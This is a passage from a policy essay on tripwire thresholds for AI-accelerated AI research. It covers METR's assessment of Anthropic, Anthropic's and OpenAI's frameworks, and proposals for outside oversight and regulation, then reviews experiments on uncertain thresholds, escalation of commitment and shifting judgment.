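After reading the assessment and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had already been crossed, though she did not present this as METR's finding. Others with access to more of the evidence were less sure. The case was close to the threshold, and better measurement tools may not arrive in time. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that the abilities that matter for AI research were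 becoming harder to measure.

Outsiders are less able to judge. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, conceded that the redactions make METR's findings difficult to verify, but said that publishing the details could help other companies go faster.

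That is a real concern, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could bring about the danger the threshold is meant to guard against. But withholding the method also means that the public learns least when the evidence of acceleration is strongest.

### Met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to go public during these weeks, and its filings show how its position changed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions.

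| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected models and its overall pace |

METR's assessment appeared between the second and third versions, though the timing alone does not show that it changed Anthropic's mind. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications."

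The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that Anthropic does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." This statement and the filing can both be true, because the system card concerns one model, while the filing concerns how fast the company expects to improve its models. Suppose progress up to the newest model is 1.8 times the baseline, and internal forecasts put the next two models at 2.2 times. The current model would not have shown a doubling, but the company would expect one, which is enough under the policy.

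Allowing expectations to count makes sense because benchmark trends lag behind the research that produces them, so a threshold that required observation could not give an early warning. For example, an index might normally rise 15 points a year, with individual models scattered about 3 points around the trend. If the pace doubles, the index takes almost five months to get 6 points above its old path, far enough to stand out from the scatter. By then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in nearly ten months at the old pace.

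However, nobody outside the company can check an expectation. The filing omits the names of the future models, the expected acceleration and its timing, and METR could not share forecasts for future models. Anthropic could fix part of this without revealing its methods. It could publish the score it expects its best internal model to reach by a certain date, have an evaluator confirm the result, and explain any large miss. Investors and the public would then learn whether the company's forecasts are good enough to trigger a response.

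Anthropic deserves credit for declaring the threshold met when it could have waited for clearer data. But the declaration was easier to make because it had so few consequences. If it had required a pause, the company would have had much more reason to conclude that 1.97 did not meet a threshold of 2.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets its thresholds for AI self-improvement much further apart than Anthropic does, and the response to the higher one is much stronger.

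| Level | What AI must do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
| Critical | Fully automate AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

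A company moving at twice its old pace would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold test. That test would also detect the danger very late, because three months at five times the 2024 pace amounts to fifteen months of progress before anyone could say the pace had been sustained. The alternative test, a superhuman research agent, could apply sooner, but whether an agent is "superhuman" is easier to dispute than a measured speed.

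OpenAI's High threshold is closer to what METR found at Anthropic. The gains Anthropic's researchers reported are roughly like having an assistant who programs in an afternoon what used to take two days. Anthropic might therefore have reached High well before its own threshold of a doubled pace.

OpenAI reported in February 2026 that its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex had not reached the High threshold for self-improvement, although it treated the model as High for cybersecurity. That classification is too old to describe the company's latest models. In November, Mowshowitz said METR's finding of a rapid acceleration at Anthropic was consistent with what OpenAI had been saying.

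Critics object that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has crossed a threshold. Under its framework, a group of employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the process. The same objection applies to Anthropic, where the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final determination. The objection is more serious at OpenAI's Critical level because the required response is so expensive, and the people who would have to stop the company also decide whether the evidence requires it.

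### Letting an outside body decide

Anthropic says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers. These third parties would decide which companies must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. Until governments set this up, auditors or standards bodies could fill the role by voluntary agreement.

METR's role in 2026 is the closest thing to a trial of this idea, and its terms improved during the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions. In the November reviews, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether it mattered. But Anthropic could still decline requests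 for data, and METR could not decide whether the company had met its threshold.

If METR had made the determination in August, the result might have been the same, since most of its researchers leaned toward thinking the July models had not crossed the line. The public would have had a more accurate description, "roughly 2" instead of "not yet," about twelve weeks sooner. But an outside body would change the decision only if it also had a rule for doubtful cases. If that rule treated a plausible crossing as a crossing, METR's finding would have been enough to trigger a response to the July models.

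An outside body also needs the right to see evidence that a company would rather withhold. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress could obtain the redacted forecasts this way, but a subpoena is a poor substitute for regular access, because a legislature can't easily review each new generation of models. An inspector with secure access could check the secret evidence and publish only the verdict, the margin of error and any disagreement among the reviewers.

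### A common threshold

Companies are harder to compare when each measures acceleration against its own past. Suppose two companies both gain 30 index points a year, but one used to gain 15 and the other 20. The first has doubled its pace and met Anthropic's threshold. The second has reached only 1.5 times its old pace and has not met the threshold, although it adds as much to the danger.

A common threshold could instead use a fixed rate, such as a certain number of points a year on the same index, and the same evidence about how much of the work AI does. Companies would then gain no advantage from having progressed quickly in the past. If crossing the threshold required every company to respond, they would also be under less pressure to delay a finding. In its policy, Anthropic asks governments to harmonize their standards of evidence for a similar reason, to avoid a race to the bottom.

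With a common threshold, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to decide whether a doubled pace or a fivefold one should count as the warning, but the measurement would still have been uncertain. METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Companies that shared a threshold would also share its flaws, including any incentive to tune their models to the index or away from it. The common test would need several measures, and an outside body to replace those that saturate.

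### California and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except reasonable ones made in good faith, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

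SB 53 was in force throughout this episode and probably changed little. The law lets each company choose its own thresholds, and it defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Faster research counts only if it contributes to such harm. Anthropic addresses the law in separate compliance documents, so breaking a promise in its scaling policy is not automatically a violation. The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" would also be hard to challenge as misleading, because the company's central estimate was below 2.

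Another limit is that when a law enforces a company's own framework, vague wording protects the company. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

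The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, would have helped more with the forecasts. Companies following it define measurable risk levels and estimate when they will develop a model that exceeds the highest level they have already reached. They report to the European Commission's AI Office, which can ask for more information. Applying this process to research acceleration would have shown a regulator Anthropic's expectations while they were still forecasts, without revealing them to competitors.

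The code also has gaps, because companies choose their own risk levels and do not have to file their main report on a model until they place it on the European market. A system such as Model 2, which speeds up research inside the company and never goes on sale, can avoid that deadline. For research acceleration, the duty to report would work better if it began when a model became available to most employees, the date METR used in its analysis.

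Securities law may have done more than any other law to make the determination public. A company selling shares is liable to investors for leaving out material facts, and Anthropic revised its account twice in fifteen days under that duty. An AI safety law could similarly require a company to update its public risk assessment within days whenever it changes its mind about a threshold.

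## Experiments on uncertain thresholds and stopping rules set in advance

When a real tripwire fails, there are usually several possible explanations. Some German states may have softened the emergency brake because they doubted the incidence figure, because closures were unpopular, or because other states were softening it too. An experimenter can change one of these conditions at a time. Most of the relevant experiments had students make decisions about small or imaginary sums of money, so they are better evidence that a mechanism exists than of how strong it would be in a ministry or a company.

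### A shared loss at an unknown point

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten. Each player started with €31 and could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought paid each member €0.05. If the group bought too few, every member lost about €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

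Half of the groups knew that they needed 150 chips. The others knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. A spinning wheel determined it after they had bought their chips. Some groups in each half also faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20.

| What the players knew | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold and the loss | 151 | 8 of 10 |
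| The threshold but not the loss | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The loss but not the threshold | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not significantly affect cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined it. Groups that knew the loss but not the threshold proposed an average target of 166 chips and pledged 158, but bought only 77. In each of the two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised.

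This is because a player loses money by buying too few chips when the others buy their share. Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine players buy 15 chips each. If the tenth also buys 15, that player ends with €32.50. Buying only the ten cheap chips would save €5 but leave the group five short, and the player would end with €22.25.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the group does best by buying all 200 chips, which leaves each player with €30, compared with €16 if nobody buys any. But if nine players buy 20 each, the tenth does better by buying only the cheap ones, ending with €38 on average. Skipping the expensive chips saves €10, costs €0.50 in lost payments, and adds a 10 percent chance of losing €15, an average loss of €1.50. Every player has the same incentive, and if they all skip the expensive chips, the group buys only 100 and is certain to suffer the loss.

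More generally, if the range of possible thresholds is R chips wide, one more expensive chip within it lowers the buyer's expected loss by 15/R euros. It also pays the buyer €0.05 and costs €1, so it is worth buying only if

15/R + 0.05 > 1, which means R < 15.8.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with ranges of different widths.

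| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. When the range widened from 10 chips to 20, no group had any chance. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly and probably come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the three rows between them.

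Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 is a large scientific achievement, yet it prevented no losses in this game, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that better measurement will make a tripwire work. However, the critical width depends on the stakes. By the same formula, a group facing a loss of €150 could cooperate over a range of up to 158 chips, so an uncertain threshold should do less damage when everyone agrees that crossing it would be a catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that countries add a penalty of their own when fear of the threshold isn't enough, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by restricting trade with countries that stayed out.

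### Unknown odds and late warnings

Players facing a range from 100 to 200 knew that every value was equally likely, but people watching a volcano or a new AI model often don't know how likely each possible threshold is. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) reports a game in which 180 students faced this kind of uncertainty. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player had €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone in it lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

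One set of groups knew that the threshold was €120. Another knew that it could be any multiple of €20 from 0 to €240, with equal odds. For the third set, a participant in another room had divided 52 balls among those values without knowing what the balls were for, and a volunteer participant drew one at the end to set the threshold. Nobody knew the odds, including the experimenters.

Groups contributed an average of €121 when they knew the threshold, €101 when they knew only the odds, and €83 when they didn't know the odds either. The €101 average was close to the €100 total that maximized a group's expected earnings, so cooperation did not fail on average. The problem was the wide variation between groups, from €58 to €122. With ten groups in each condition, the further drop to €83 is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for how each group began. The experiment is therefore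 stronger evidence that uncertain thresholds hurt cooperation than that unknown odds hurt it further.

Groups that gave more in the first round also gave more later. With unknown odds, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.24 between the target a group first proposed and what it went on to give. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early spending is a credible signal because it costs money and a proposal does not. This is plausible, and 40 percent of the players in this condition said they had given less than planned because others gave little. But a group of generous people would give a lot in every round even if nobody paid attention to signals, so the correlation does not prove that early spending persuades others.

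In real life, evidence often improves as danger approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated the game with 240 people at an Australian university, using dollars. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that the threshold lay within a narrower range.

| What players knew in the second half | Average total | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
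|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 42% |
| $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The known and fully uncertain conditions gave results close to the earlier ones, which is the best replication in this literature. The wide warning hardly helped, because it raised contributions only slightly and ruled out the low thresholds that most groups would have met anyway. The narrow warning clearly raised contributions, but with so few groups, the increase in the chance of success from 42 to 61 percent could be luck.

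Even after the narrow warning, most groups chose a risky target. A total of $132, or $22 a person, would have made them safe, but only two of the ten groups gave that much. The rest tended to aim for $120, the middle of the range. With a total of $120, a player with $20 left had even odds of keeping all of it or only $2, an average of $11. If everyone had given $2 more, each would have kept $18 for certain. The groups treated the best estimate of the threshold as the threshold itself, which is the mistake a guard band is meant to prevent.

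### Stopping a failing project

A company deciding whether to stop its own project can't rely on anyone else's contributions, but it may still refuse to stop. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people keep investing in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, business students chose which of a company's divisions to fund and then learned how it had done. Those whose choice had done badly gave it more of the next budget than students who had inherited the same bad choice from someone else. Staw argued that people who feel responsible for a decision want to justify it.

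The finding that responsibility makes people persist has not held up well. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a page in an online record of replications, lists one failed attempt and one with mixed results. In the failed attempt, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), the 365 participants simply invested more in the more promising projects. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports partial support. Responsibility may make people persist, but the effect is too uncertain to be the main reason for adopting a tripwire.

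In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw compared six ways of reducing escalation. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, summarize the results. Three methods reduced investment after bad news:

- having people write down minimum targets and change policy if the project missed them;
- making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker's reputation;
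- telling people that others would judge how they decided, not how the project turned out.

Asking people to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not seem to help. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one replication, which failed, but that study tested the effects of accountability, so it leaves the result on minimum targets unconfirmed.

Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran a more realistic test with senior executives deciding whether to continue with a failing new product. Neither giving them better information nor having them write their own stopping rule at the launch did much to reduce their bias toward continuing. Committing them to a rule that somebody else had set worked better, and giving the decision to a new person worked marginally better still, but neither method removed the bias completely.

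The two studies found different results for targets that people set for themselves. One possible reason is that executives who believe in a product choose a target they expect it to meet, or find reasons to excuse a miss afterward. If so, who sets the threshold matters as well as when it is set. An AI company that sets its own capability thresholds is using a method closer to the one that did little for the executives than to the one that worked.

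Handing the decision to someone new may also help less than it appears. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) varied whether managers had made the original launch decision and how favorable their initial information was. Managers escalated even when they had not made the original decision. The main cause of escalation was that managers gave too much weight to their early optimism when bad news arrived. A new manager who has read the same optimistic launch plan could therefore make the same mistake. In 1989, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested separating the first decision from later ones in a working organization and found conditional support for it.

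Information does sometimes help. Pala and colleagues gave business students bad news about a supermarket strategy they had supported, then let them invest up to €1 million more in it. Students with no help invested an average of €624,000. Those who received a diagram of how the company's problems affected one another invested €433,000, and a plain list of the important factors reduced investment almost as much. A prepared list like this may be easier to use than general advice to think carefully.

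### Near misses and equivocal results

Most escalation experiments give people clearly bad news, but a tripwire is hardest to apply when the news is mixed. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999), in *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality on Escalation of Commitment*, had participants spend money on marketing a software product over several rounds. Early results were clear for some participants and ambiguous for others, and then everyone received bad results. Only the participants whose early results had been ambiguous escalated. Having a standard to judge the results by reduced the effect.

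This is probably the closest experimental match to a slow indicator near its threshold. It suggests that a period of ambiguous readings can do lasting damage, because people keep spending even after the evidence becomes clear. That is a reason to set a standard before the ambiguous period begins.

A standard can encourage people to continue when the result falls just short of it. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 MBA students a case about a company that makes car valves. All of them saw that a new product's market share had slipped from 25.25 percent after one year to 23.75 percent after two. Only half were told that the product needed a share of at least 25 percent.

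Students who knew about the minimum were more likely to continue, although the product had just failed to meet it. They also judged its performance less harshly, rating its badness 4.17 on average, compared with 5.03 without the minimum. Liang attributes this to the goal-gradient effect, the tendency to try harder as a goal gets closer. The stopping rule had become a target that seemed within reach. It had this effect even on students who had not made the original launch decision, so bringing in a new decision-maker did not prevent it.

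This result needs replication because it comes from a single business case with about thirty people in each condition. It is compatible with the software experiment if a standard makes a clear failure harder to deny but makes a narrow miss look like near success. The students also knew the minimum but were not bound to act on it. Their effective threshold was below 23.75 percent, and the written rule may have helped lower it. A policy could reduce this risk by stating what happens after a narrow miss, such as a fixed response that nobody can postpone by promising to do better next quarter.

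### Small steps and shifting categories

The sorites problem shows why no single small step seems decisive. In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman (2009) tested whether people judge a change more leniently when it comes in small steps. Participants approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in jars of pennies, and the estimators had a reason to exaggerate. Participants accepted inflated estimates more readily when the exaggeration had grown gradually than when it appeared all at once.

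The result fits the precedent problem in tripwires, where each accepted reading makes the next one look normal. It should carry limited weight until independent researchers confirm it. Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies the allegations.

David Levari and colleagues (2018) found that people's categories can also change. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, they showed participants a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue, even when the researchers warned them about it and paid them to stay consistent. People also broadened their categories of threatening faces and unethical research proposals when those became rare. When blue dots became more common, people's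 category of blue narrowed.

The second direction is more worrying for a slowly worsening indicator. A volcano committee that has seen strong earthquakes every month may stop counting moderate ones as alarming, without anyone deciding to change the standard. In a quiet period, the same committee might raise alarms over trivial events. A numerical threshold such as 100 cases per 100,000 people resists this drift better than a description such as "significantly help," because people must reinterpret the description each time. Unlike people judging dots in seconds, who have no record of earlier cases to check, a committee could reduce the drift by regularly grading a few old cases alongside new ones.

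Turning a gradual trend into a yes-or-no record can make people notice it. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Grace Liu and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a graph of rising winter temperatures and others a record of whether a lake had frozen each year, with an equivalent warming trend in both. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the freezing record thought climate change was having a greater impact, a moderate difference of 0.4 standard deviations.

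Follow-up experiments suggested that the yes-or-no record worked by creating an illusion of sudden change. A tripwire does much the same when it turns a rising number into "crossed" or "not crossed," which helps get attention. But people may then expect the danger to have jumped at the threshold, and feel misled when the next week looks like the last. Another limitation is that the experiments measured what people thought, and a committee can think a trend is serious without acting on it.

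### How far the results apply to boards and governments

The group games resemble several governments or AI companies deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster they would all suffer. They are much weaker evidence about whether one company will obey its own rule. They also simplify rivalry, because the players were anonymous, had equal resources, and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. Cooperation should be easier for real negotiators because they know each other and can build in inspections and penalties, but harder because they have unequal stakes and can dispute the evidence.

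Everyone in these games also received the same information about the threshold. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that disagreement over where thresholds for action lie, or whether events have crossed them, can block a joint response. It cites climate negotiations and says the problem is equally relevant to AI. That may well be right, but the games show that cooperation can collapse even when everyone agrees on exactly how uncertain the threshold is, so disagreement would be a further obstacle.

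The escalation studies used more suitable participants, including senior executives, but made the task simpler than it is in practice by supplying the sales figures and market shares. At an AI company, employees often produce the estimate that determines whether the company must act, and Karnofsky has described how much pressure that put on Anthropic's risk assessments. A laboratory participant can ignore an unfavorable figure but usually can't commission a more favorable one. A board, however, has minutes, lawyers and outside advisers to remind it of its promises. The Women's Health Initiative combined boundaries fixed in advance with an independent board, much like the two methods that worked best on executives. In 2002, the board recommended stopping when the results crossed those boundaries.

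Experimenters also usually decide beforehand that the project is failing, so continuing counts as the mistake. Biogen could not be sure of that when it stopped the aducanumab trials, and it later concluded that stopping had been the mistake. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers that distinguish persisting with a failing project from abandoning a promising one, and found that the two mistakes affect later escalation differently. A board that has just lost a good project to its own stopping rule may therefore treat the next borderline case differently from a board that has just wasted money on a bad project.
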